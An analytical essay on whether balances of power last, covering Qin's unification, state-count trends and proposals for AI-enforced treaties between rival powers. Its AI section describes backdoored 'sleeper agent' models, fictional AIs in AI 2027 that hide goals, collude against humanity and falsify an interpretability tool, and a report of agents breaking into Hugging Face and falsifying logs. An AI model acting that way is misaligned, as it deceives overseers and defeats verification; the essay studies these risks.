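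Since 2009 the European Union's treaties have included a procedure for leaving, and Britain left under it in 2020. No other member threatened to stop Britain by force. War between members has become very unlikely, but the Union is not a settlement, because each member still has its own armed forces and can leave.

The European Union is also weak evidence that peace can last without a guarantor. American troops have been in Western Europe throughout its existence, which has protected its members against outsiders and made them less afraid of each other. It is unknown whether trade and shared institutions would have been enough to keep the peace without those troops.

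### Settlements with nobody outside

Civil wars and federations exist within a larger world, and outsiders have often helped to end the wars. *How Civil Wars End* (Howard and Stark, 2017) argues that negotiated settlements became usual in the 1990s because of a new international norm, which arose when the United States was the only superpower. If this is right, even the good results that Gromes found for agreements since 1990 may depend partly on outside pressure and help. However, in the interview *How Can Sustainable Peace Be Achieved?*, published by the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, Gromes says that peacekeepers did not preserve peace in any of the most difficult cases.

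The American and Swiss unions had no outside guarantor when some of their members broke away. The remaining members enforced the settlement themselves, with 23 states against 11 in the United States and a large majority of the population in Switzerland. A union can therefore enforce its own settlement if the members who support it are stronger than any group likely to leave. Members also have to believe that this majority will not turn on them next, and the Swiss winners made that easier to believe by treating the losers well.

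Members of a union can restrain one another only if there are enough of them. In a union of ten equal powers, six can restrain the other four, but in a union of two, neither can call on anyone else. Egypt and Syria united in 1958 and separated in 1961, and Czechoslovakia split into its two republics in 1993. England and Scotland have stayed together since 1707, but England had about five times as many people, so theirs was never a union of equals. The last two great powers would have the hardest time settling their rivalry, unless other states together could hold the balance between them.

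Nuclear weapons create a further difficulty that the Swiss did not face. Dufour could defeat Lucerne because Lucerne could not destroy Zurich or Bern. A majority of the world's states could not defeat a member that had kept a secure nuclear arsenal, at least not without unacceptable losses. Members would have to give up such arsenals before enforcement was possible, and until all had done so, no outside power could protect those that disarmed first.

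## What happened to past systems of rival states

Great powers have rarely given up their armies by treaty, so most of the evidence on how balances end comes from rivals that never agreed to unite. For a long time scholars relied mainly on Europe, where no state conquered all the others. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined systems outside modern Europe in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, and rejected Waltz's 1993 claim that hegemony had led back to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

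### Balance and hegemony outside Europe

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, who wrote the article with six others, also edited *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). Its eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

The editors called a system balanced if it had at least two great powers, and hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. A hegemon, in their sense, controls other states' foreign policies but need not abolish those states. They counted an action as balancing only if it was meant to stop a potential hegemon, so joining the strongest power against a local enemy did not qualify.

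Hegemony was the usual outcome in these cases. The book also counts how many decades systems spent in each kind of polarity over most of known international history. According to a blogger's summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), balancing played a role only about half of the time. That figure is second-hand, and it covers balancing (what states do) rather than balance (how power ends up distributed). If both were present about half of the time, Waltz was wrong, and so is the view that hegemony is the natural condition.

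Other scholars get very different shares. Analysts at the Stimson Center call multipolarity by far the most common system in history, while Levine and Modica found hegemonies 37 per cent of the time in China, India and Europe. The share depends heavily on where one draws the edge of a system. Kaufman and colleagues treat the Roman Empire as dominating its system, even though it did not control the Parthian Empire to the east. Rome and Parthia fought on and off for more than 250 years and neither conquered the other, so counting both as part of one system would make it a balance.

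A state can also be a hegemon in the book's sense without eliminating its neighbours. Korea acknowledged the superiority of Ming China but kept its own king and army. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that one state often comes to dominate a region than that it eliminates all the others.

Kaufman and colleagues consider several reasons why some systems end in hegemony and others do not. One is administration, since a conqueror that can tax and conscript its new subjects can use their money and soldiers for its next conquest, while one that cannot has to use up its strength on garrisons. Another is the arrival of new powers, as when Russia and later the United States joined the European system from its edges and helped to stop whichever state was strongest at the centre. Local loyalties also matter, because people attached to their own state are more likely to rebel against an empire.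 Where several states want hegemony, an alliance that weakens one of them may make it easier for another to achieve it.

They found that geography had no consistent effect. The Aegean was a barrier to the Persians, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean for transport. Mountains may have kept Greece divided, but they did not stop the Medes from uniting Iran.

*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books, also rejects the idea that balance is the normal condition of international relations. It separates theories about why states balance from theories about why power ends up evenly divided. In a blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), the reviewer concedes that a weak version of balance-of-power theory might survive if it gave up Waltz's predictions about outcomes. Under that version, states might usually try to balance and still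 fail, so the theory would give little reason to expect a balance to last.

The small number of independent cases is a more serious weakness. Two of the eight studies are about Rome, which belongs to the same connected region as Assyria, Persia and Greece. That leaves perhaps four separate regions: the Mediterranean and Near East, India, East Asia and the Americas. Even if a single state had come to dominate each region, that result would occur about one time in twenty if the chance in each were only 47 per cent.

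### How Qin conquered its rivals

China's Warring States are the best-known example of a balance that ended in conquest. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Hui compares them with early modern Europe to find out why two similar systems ended so differently.

Hui dates the Chinese system from 656 BC, when the state of Qi led an alliance against Chu, a strong southern power. For three centuries the system behaved much as Waltz would expect. Jin checked Chu in 632 BC. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC but expanded too far, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473 BC. Wei later became the strongest state, until Qi defeated it in two wars between 354 and 340 BC.

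Her European period runs for 320 years, from 1495 to 1815. In China, 320 years after 656 BC, there were still several great powers, and Qin, the eventual winner, was still weaker than Qi. The survival of Europe's balance until 1815 is therefore weaker evidence of permanence than it seems.

From 356 BC, Qin's rulers replaced aristocrats with officials chosen on merit and extended their administration down to individual households. They gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything above subsistence and introduced universal conscription. Soldiers could earn land and servants for a victory, or torture and death for deserting. Other states had tried similar reforms, but Qin applied them more thoroughly, and it then began to attack:

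| | 656–357 BC | 356–221 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving great powers | 161 | 95 |
| Wars that Qin started | 11 (7%) | 51 (54%) |

Qin won 47 of those 51 wars. Its rivals responded with an alliance only eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of the eight. The other six leading states were too busy taking land from each other to unite more often, and they attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars in the second period. It was also unclear which state to fear, because Qi was at least as strong as Qin until 288 BC.

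Qin was good at dividing its enemies. In 312 BC its king offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi, but handed over only six. Chu attacked without its ally and lost. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

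By then Qin had held about half of the system's territory for a decade. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, a state with more than half of all resources can take the rest, but the alliance's victory in 247 BC suggests that the outcome was still open. The end came quickly. Qin conquered Han in 230 BC, then Zhao, Wei, Chu and Yan, and finally Qi in 221 BC. Its rivals' own reforms made this easier, because they had built orderly administrations that a conqueror could take over whole. (The Qin dynasty collapsed 15 years later, but the Han dynasty soon restored the empire.)

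### Why nobody did the same in Europe

Hui argues that the early contenders for control of Europe were too badly organised to win. The kings of France and their Habsburg rivals hired mercenaries instead of conscripting their subjects, borrowed more than they could repay and sold public offices. These methods produced large armies quickly but kept both governments close to bankruptcy. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, and rulers who could barely tax their own people gained little from conquering others. Qin also slaughtered defeated armies to stop its enemies from recovering, which Europeans rarely did.

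Revolutionary France came closest to following Qin. It introduced conscription, reformed its taxes and promoted people on merit, and by 1810 Napoleon dominated most of continental Europe. But he depended on allies, who supplied half of the 600,000 troops he mobilised against Russia in 1812. Qin had raised the same number from its own people to invade Chu, although France alone probably had more inhabitants than all the Warring States together. France's sudden changes also alarmed the other powers more than Qin's gradual rise had, and Britain was rich enough to tempt France's allies away.

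On this account, Europe's balance survived partly because the strongest states were inefficient, and such a balance lasts only until one of them improves. Hui thinks the balance survived the Second World War because Germany and Japan faced opponents that had also improved.

The path Europe took looks somewhat accidental. Charles VII of France created a standing army in 1445 and raised taxes sharply, but his successors chose the easier methods when they invaded Italy in 1494. Hui suggests that if they had carried his reforms further, Europe might have developed more like China. Two cases cannot establish this, because ancient China and early modern Europe differed in many other ways. Hui does not think anyone could have predicted either outcome.

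### Mountains and fertile plains

A geographical explanation depends less on chance. Jared Diamond argued that mountains, forests and a jagged coastline kept Europe divided, while two great river valleys helped to unite China. Critics reply that China is more mountainous than Europe. Mountains cover over 37 per cent of modern China but little more than 10 per cent of Europe.

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests the idea with a simulation. The model divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. The main tests use the 28,822 hexagons that cover most of Eurasia and North Africa. The simulation runs from 1000 BC, when each hexagon is an independent state, to AD 1500.

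In every period some neighbouring hexagons come into conflict, and fertile ones do so more often because they are more tempting to seize. If the two belong to different states, there is a war over them. The winner takes the disputed hexagon but not the rest of the loser's territory. Hexagons on a state's border can also secede. State i's chance of beating state j is

Yi / [(Yi + Yj)(1 + T)]

Yi and Yj are the total farm output of each state, and T measures how rough, hot or cold the harsher of the two hexagons is. If one state produces 60 units and the other 40, the chances are:

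| Harshness (T) | Larger state wins | Smaller state wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 15% | 10% | 75% |

The larger state is one and a half times as likely to win as the smaller one, whatever the terrain, so leads tend to grow, as in the gambler's game when the richer player has the better odds. Mountains only slow this growth, but the delay gives separate regions time to form large states of their own and secession more time to undo conquests.

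Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues then changed the map to see which features mattered:

| Differences left on the map | Result |
|---|---|
| Terrain and fertility | China unifies early, Europe stays divided |
| Terrain only | China still unifies faster |
| Fertility only | China still unifies faster |
| Neither | Both move towards unification at a similar pace |

The World (2023) quotes their summary of the third result: "Take away topography, and we continue to observe more rapid unification in China." The North China Plain is so productive that whoever holds it can dominate the rest of China. Terrain has the same effect because Europe's mountains separate Spain and Italy from France, while China's highest ground is mostly in the south and west and leaves the northern plain open.

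The simulated states have no allies or strategy and cannot improve their weapons, yet Europe stays divided, so geography can explain its division up to 1500 without counter-coalitions. But geography in the model affects the pace of unification, and a simulation that stops in 1500 cannot show that Europe would have stayed divided forever. By 1500, ships were becoming good enough to carry armies across rough seas. The model also makes states in Africa and the Americas grow faster than they actually did. Disease and the slow spread of maize may account for the difference.

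Hui had dismissed the geographic explanation because mountains and great rivers separated the Chinese states too. In the simulation, the position of the barriers matters more than their number, which addresses part of her objection. The simulation does not test her own explanation, because it gives every state the same quality of government. A fertile plain may have made unification likely, and Qin's reforms may have determined which state achieved it and when.

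Enemies from outside may also have helped to unite China. Peter Turchin argues that war with steppe nomads pushed farming societies to form larger and stronger states. If Turchin is right, strong outsiders can help to end a balance of power, which Levine and Modica expect them to preserve.

### The Concert of Europe

After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers tried to manage their balance deliberately. Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and, from 1818, France consulted each other about disputes that might lead to war, an arrangement historians call the Concert of Europe. When Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, for example, they agreed at a conference in London that it should be independent and neutral, so that none of them would control it.

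The five great powers in the Concert of Europe fought no war against each other until 1854. But the Concert was not a settlement, because each member kept its army and could ignore the others. Hui thinks it began to decay as early as the 1820s. Between 1854 and 1871, every member fought at least one of the others. Even so, all five were still great powers in 1914, though by then Prussia led a united Germany.

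### Three thousand years of fewer states

The strongest historical argument for a single world power is that the number of independent political units has fallen enormously. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that some 600,000 existed around 1000 BC, most of them villages, compared with fewer than 200 in his own time. The ancient figure is based on guesses about population and the size of communities. Carneiro extended the trend and expected a world state by about 2300. The political scientist Rein Taagepera, who studied the sizes of large states through history, arrived at a date more than a thousand years after that.

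Much of that gap comes from the shape of the curve. If the number of units fell from 600,000 to 160 over 3,000 years at a constant rate, it halved about every 250 years and would reach one around the year 3800. To reach one by 2300, it would have to halve about every 44 years.

Since 1978 the number of independent states has risen rather than fallen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193. This exaggerates the increase, because Switzerland, the defeated Axis powers and several other countries were not founding members, but the number of independent states has at least doubled since 1945. Most of the new ones had been colonies, and others came out of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Robert Jackson, whom Kaufman and colleagues cite, thinks that a new international norm of national self-determination was critical in ending Europe's colonial empires. Adding the years since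 1978 to the constant-rate calculation moves the projected date of a world state from about 3800 to about 4000.

A simple count also gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. Taagepera and Markku Laakso devised a measure that avoids this, called the effective number. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of all the shares. If one state has half of the world's power and 199 others divide the rest equally, the effective number is only about 4, even though there are 200 states. Power can therefore become more concentrated while the number of states rises.

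The number of great powers matters more to whether a balance survives, and it has not fallen steadily to one. By the usual counts there were eight in 1914, two during the Cold War and one in the 1990s. Many scholars now count two or three.

### The Holy Roman Empire

People cite the mergers of small German states as evidence that rival states eventually give way to a single power. Those states belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, which is said to have contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648. That is a common estimate for the larger territories, but the total is well over 1,000 with the tiny estates of the imperial knights. Most of the same territory now belongs to about seven countries that lie wholly or mostly within the old borders: Germany, Austria, the Czech Republic, Belgium, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Liechtenstein.

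Calling these territories sovereign is more doubtful. The treaties of 1648 allowed them to make alliances, but not against the emperor or the Empire, and imperial courts could hear cases against their rulers. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues define a state as an organisation with a near-monopoly of violence over a fixed territory. They think the Empire was perhaps a single state by this definition under Otto I in the tenth century, but most likely not under Francis I in the eighteenth.

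The trend therefore depends on the starting date. A count that begins with Otto goes from one state to about 300, then to the 39 members of the German Confederation of 1815 (which covered much of the same area), and then to seven.

Most of the small German territories survived for over 150 years after 1648 rather than steadily losing out to stronger neighbours. They then disappeared within a few years, mainly between 1803 and 1806, when French victories allowed Napoleon to reorganise Germany.

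### Why fewer need not mean one

Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. It now has more than 40. China had more than a hundred states early in the first millennium BC, then seven major ones, then a single empire. The number of states fell for centuries in both places, so a decline alone is not enough to predict how many states will remain.

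The number of independent states may not keep falling at a constant rate, because later halvings can be harder than earlier ones. Reducing 600,000 villages to 300,000 mostly meant absorbing communities that could barely defend themselves, while going from two powers to one means overcoming the strongest remaining rival. The pressures that eliminate small states may also ease once the remaining ones are large enough. In the simple version of Hirshleifer's model, five rivals were too poor to last but four were not. But size doesn't guarantee survival. Qin conquered its last six rivals within ten years, though they had survived centuries of war.

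### How far the past is a guide

Outsiders ended some past balances. For about a century, the Song, the Jin and the Western Xia divided most of what is now China between them. The Mongols then conquered all three between 1227 and 1279. A worldwide balance would have no outsiders to end it by invasion, or to save it as Russia and the United States saved Europe's.

Weapons have also changed. A state whose army Qin had defeated had no nuclear weapons with which to destroy Qin's cities, so the ancient record probably makes eliminating the last few rivals look easier than it would be today.

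Faster change may make it harder for rivals to stop a rising state. Qin took 135 years to get from its first reforms to its final victory, and the other states failed to stop it despite having several chances. The rivals of a country whose economy doubled every year would have far less time.

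## Whether AI systems could enforce a permanent settlement

A settlement among all the great powers would have no outside guarantor, and its members could not easily coerce one that had kept its nuclear weapons. Some writers think AI could enforce the settlement instead. Under their proposal, rivals would build a system whose goal was to uphold their treaty, then give it control of enough force to stop any of them from breaking away.

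In *Superintelligence*, under the heading "unification by treaty", Bostrom thought that rivals with superintelligent AI could gain a great deal from a treaty. The main obstacle would be checking that everyone complied and punishing anyone who did not, and superintelligence might make both easier. The rivals would still have to agree on how to divide the gains.

### How the rivals would bind themselves

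The rivals would start by negotiating terms, and AI systems could compare far more possible deals than diplomats can. They might also reduce the bluffing that Fearon blames for some wars. Two governments could show their war plans to a system they both trusted, which would report only each side's chance of winning and delete the rest.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government could build an AI system to enforce a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the text and to aim to enforce it. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. From time to time, it would reload the original and use it to check that the working copies' goals had not drifted as they learned.

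MacAskill thinks two countries could use the same method for a treaty if each could verify that all the other's military and police AIs, including robots, were aligned with the treaty. Each country could keep its weapons at home, but they would not fire in breach of the treaty. This works only once machines do most of the fighting, because human soldiers could still carry out orders that breach it.

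The change of control would be the riskiest moment, as disarmament was in the civil wars Walter studied. The rivals could reduce the risk by converting their forces in small batches. If each converts 1 per cent at a time and inspects the other's batch before continuing, a country that cheats gains a lead of only about 1 per cent. Near the end, a country that had held back a few units would face an enforcer with almost all the forces of both sides, provided the earlier conversions were genuine. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since even a small hidden stock might deter the enforcer.

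### Programs that read each other

The idea that machines could make binding promises has a basis in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so if they play only once they both defect and get 1. Both would prefer to get 3, but neither can rely on the other's promise.

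In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 3. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It doesn't require a second round, reputation or an outside enforcer.

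The rule is fragile, because a single extra space in one program would make both defect. Later researchers found more robust versions. One kind of program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Another, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each also has a small chance, say 5 per cent, of cooperating without running the simulation. The simulations then stop after about 20 levels on average, and both programs cooperate. Against such a program, one that always defects gets 5 in one game out of 20 and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is much worse than it would get by cooperating.

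These results assume that each player can understand the other's program and that each player runs the program it shows. Those are the hardest things to establish between states. For example, a government could display a peaceful AI and run a different one.

Language models can already predict how some programs will behave by reading their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 short programs for playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless strings.

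They also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. Some copies were told to maximise their score, some to do so without exploiting others, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. In a simulation of how such populations would evolve, cooperators could last in the prisoner's dilemma, but so could deceivers. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the copies told only to maximise their score displaced both.

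The experiment is sound but is a weak test of Tennenholtz's idea. Each match lasted ten moves, so players could deter cheating by retaliating, which doesn't require reading anyone's code. The programs read their opponents' code mostly at the beginning and later relied on earlier moves. They were also short scripts in an ordinary programming language, which are much easier to understand than the models that wrote them.

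### Can anyone inspect an AI's goals?

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Someone who has the weights still cannot tell what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An AI system enforcing a treaty could have a similar hidden trigger, such as a phrase that made it obey one country.

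The rivals could make such sabotage harder by training the enforcer together. Each would approve the data and the code and contribute some of the random numbers used in training. Each could also repeat parts of the training on its own computers and check that the results matched. Matching results would show that both had followed the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure had produced a system with the agreed goal.

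A settlement might also fail because the AI systems that negotiate it betray both sides. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to replace their superintelligences with Consensus-1, a successor that the two systems design together and that is supposed to want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch America replace its chips, but the governments have guarded only against each other, and both AIs have hidden goals. The treaty is a real compromise between the AIs at humanity's expense, and Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone the following year.

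This is fiction, and its AIs are hostile by assumption, but it illustrates a weakness in using AI to verify AI. Earlier in the same ending, the American system builds a tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool gives correct answers in every test but falsely reports that the system's thoughts are harmless. Any tool used to inspect an enforcer therefore needs inspecting too, as does any tool used for that second inspection.

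Defenders of AI-enforced treaties reply that people never have perfect proof and still sign contracts. Using several different tests can also reduce the chance of missing sabotage. Three independent tests that each catch 80 per cent of sabotage would together miss less than 1 per cent of it, but if any sabotage that evades one test also evades the others, they would miss 20 per cent, the same as a single test.

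How much doubt a government should accept depends on what it expects without a treaty. Suppose two equal rivals would each get half of everything under a settlement, but a government gets nothing if the other has sabotaged the enforcer. The settlement is still the better choice if the chance of sabotage is below these limits:

| What happens without a settlement | Value to each side | Highest acceptable chance of sabotage |
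|---|---|---|
| War that costs each side 0.3 | 0.20 | 60% |
| War that costs each side 0.1 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Armed peace that costs 3% of output | 0.485 | 3% |

Governments that think war is coming could therefore accept an enforcer whose reliability is fairly doubtful. Those that expect an armed peace to continue would need to be almost certain that the enforcer would work, unless they also thought the peace carried a serious risk of war. A belief that balances of power can last would make a settlement harder to reach.

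### Reaching a deal before someone wins

Leaders might refuse even a reliable AI enforcer, because it would take away their final say over war. Defenders of the idea expect this reluctance to fade. They argue that by the time leaders face this choice, armies and economies will already depend on AI, and the systems that leaders trust with everything else will be recommending the treaty. Leaders would only need to trust those systems enough to prefer the treaty to falling hopelessly behind within months.

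Dependence on AI could make a leader accept a bad treaty as easily as a good one. In the disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, officials come to rely on their AI for nearly everything before it proposes Consensus-1. In the other ending, by December 2027 the American and Chinese governments have both been working on ways to enforce an agreement. Neither wants to look weak, and neither believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty, so at first they do nothing.

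A leading country may also see no reason to bargain. In the disastrous ending, China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and the American president rejects them because his country is winning. If AI raises the chance of a decisive victory faster than it improves countries' ability to make reliable promises, a settlement may come too late. Nobody has shown whether victory or a settlement will come first. A country might win with only an advantage in weapons, while a settlement requires trustworthy AI, ways to verify it and the consent of every major power.

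The AI Futures Project tries to solve this problem in *AI 2040* by slowing AI down before asking anyone to trust it. The scenario recommends Plan A, which Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, summarises in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan begins with an agreement under which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Only a few companies can design or make such chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. The planners estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

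If the deal collapsed, neither side should be able to race ahead with the computers it had gained while the deal held. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one safeguard, putting new data centres in third countries. America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland.

The hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's chips limits how long the deal can last. According to Alexander, the planners calculate that a secret project on those chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. But better software lets the same chips do more. If efficiency doubled every year, the hidden chips would match the starting capacity of all the world's chips in about six years, or in about twelve if it doubled every two years. Plan A therefore also includes measures to slow the discovery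 of better methods.

A commenter on *AI 2040* proposed stricter secrecy among researchers, with Chinese officials permanently present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient method and could run it secretly. Counting chips would no longer make a promise not to do so believable, and the agreement would survive only if each government feared the technology enough to leave it alone.

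Plan A uses the time it gains to develop AIs about as capable as the best human experts, keep them confined, and have them work on making AI trustworthy. Around 2040, when the two governments are very confident of success, they give AI systems final authority over nuclear weapons and other means of overthrowing the established order. Elected and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but the AI would refuse a command to launch missiles in a coup. A permanent settlement requires this transfer of hard power, which comes more than a decade after the first inspections.

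### Why a small agreement might grow

Plan A also shows how one agreement could lead to another. Once the rivals have limited AI, economic growth becomes the next danger. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. If the two economies started equal, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. The two countries in the scenario therefore extend inspection from data centres to the special zones where AI-run industry is expanding.

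Each step also makes the next one easier. Inspectors who already visit every data centre can check for a second kind of violation with little extra work, and governments learn whether their rival keeps its word. Some defenders of AI-enforced treaties expect this process to end in permanent disarmament, because they think nobody who accepts the terms would want to reopen them.

That argument assumes the rivals agree about how their power will change. If two equal countries each expect to be stronger in ten years, both will want a temporary deal now and better terms later. Permanence also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, as Fearon pointed out in a 1998 article on international cooperation. Suppose a country loses 3 units by delaying a deal for a year. Waiting is then worthwhile if it improves a one-year deal by more than 3 units, or a hundred-year deal by more than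 0.03 units a year.

The record is mixed. The American states replaced their weak first union with a much stronger one within a decade. The members of the European Union have deepened their agreements for over half a century but kept their own armies. Arms control between rivals has often gone backwards. Alexander himself cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Plan A's handover to AI is partly a response to this record, on the view that human governments probably would not keep their agreement for many decades.

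Friedman makes a similar objection to the early stages in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but it gives the country no reason to keep accepting the rule after its leaders or relative strength change. Friedman also disputes Alexander's description of the plan as "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes.

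### Commitments as threats

A machine that can bind a state to a promise can also bind it to a threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could submit a program that cooperates half the time if B's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. B's best response is to always cooperate, which gives B 1.5 on average instead of 1. A then gets 4 on average, instead of the 3 it would get if both always cooperated. This is also a program equilibrium if B's program cooperates only with that exact program and defects against every other, because A would then get at most 1 by changing its program.

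If B uses the same strategy, each program requires complete cooperation from the other but does not cooperate completely itself, so both defect and get 1 each. Whoever commits first has the advantage, as in the game of chicken, where a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, though they crash if both do it.

In a 2019 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo called this the problem of commitment races. An agent that reasons carefully about consequences can see that committing early would force others to adapt to it, so it has a reason to commit before thinking things through. It may also avoid learning what others have committed to, because a threat works only on someone who knows about it. More intelligence does not remove the temptation, since a smarter agent can see the advantage of committing sooner.

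B could make unfair demands unprofitable by committing to give in only 60 per cent of the time. A would then average 2.8 (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) by making the demand, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. B would lose a little each time it refused, but A would have no reason to make the demand. This works if A learns of B's policy before committing itself and if both agree on what is fair. States of unequal strength often disagree about fairness, and the stronger one might regard 4 against 1.5 as a just reflection of its power.

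The same technology could therefore produce a peaceful settlement or an ultimatum that nobody can withdraw. Rivals could agree not to build machines that carry out threats, but they would need to verify compliance before the machines existed.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

Technical work has so far concentrated on the more modest task of checking how countries use AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. According to the report, many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Friedman says the AI Futures Project acknowledges in its own assessment that many essential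 systems do not exist.

Even a complete system of this kind would not show that an AI controlling an army would keep to a treaty. Companies cannot yet guarantee how their own systems will behave in ordinary tests. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

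Official talks between the United States and China have been narrower still. The two governments held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The most significant result came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

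In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, noted that the White House had given no starting date for the channel. It was also unclear which incidents would require its use or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

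The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can keep an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be nearly the most that current relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

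In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions, the meeting produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The same day, Trump told a meeting of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

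None of this comes close to a transfer of hard power, and on military decisions the two governments are moving in the opposite direction. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his account and a vaguer Chinese one, in which AI is to be kept under human control. To enforce a permanent settlement, an AI would need the authority over weapons that, by Bessent's account, both presidents have agreed to withhold.

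## Whether distance in space could preserve a balance

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill raises the possibility that rivals that will not hand their weapons to a common enforcer could still coexist if they lived too far apart to conquer each other. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until someone found a way past them, but a defensive advantage that remained once there was nothing left to invent would be permanent. MacAskill thinks widespread colonisation of space might create such an advantage, because star systems may be far easier to hold than to take.

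The first division of the stars could then last indefinitely. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first. If each system went to whoever arrived first, the groups most powerful when colonisation began would hold most of them for good. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

Distance in space is the strongest candidate for preserving a balance permanently, since it does not require allies to keep their word or leaders to stay calm. But MacAskill only describes what would follow if star systems were easy to defend, which depends partly on physics.

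### An attack across ten light years

Suppose two powers hold stars ten light years apart. Light from a launch takes ten years to reach the defender, so the longest possible warning is the attacker's travel time minus ten years:

| Speed compared with light | Travel time | Longest warning | Energy of each kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 90 years | 0.1 megatons |
| 50% | 20 years | 10 years | 3 megatons |
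| 90% | 11.1 years | 13 months | 28 megatons |
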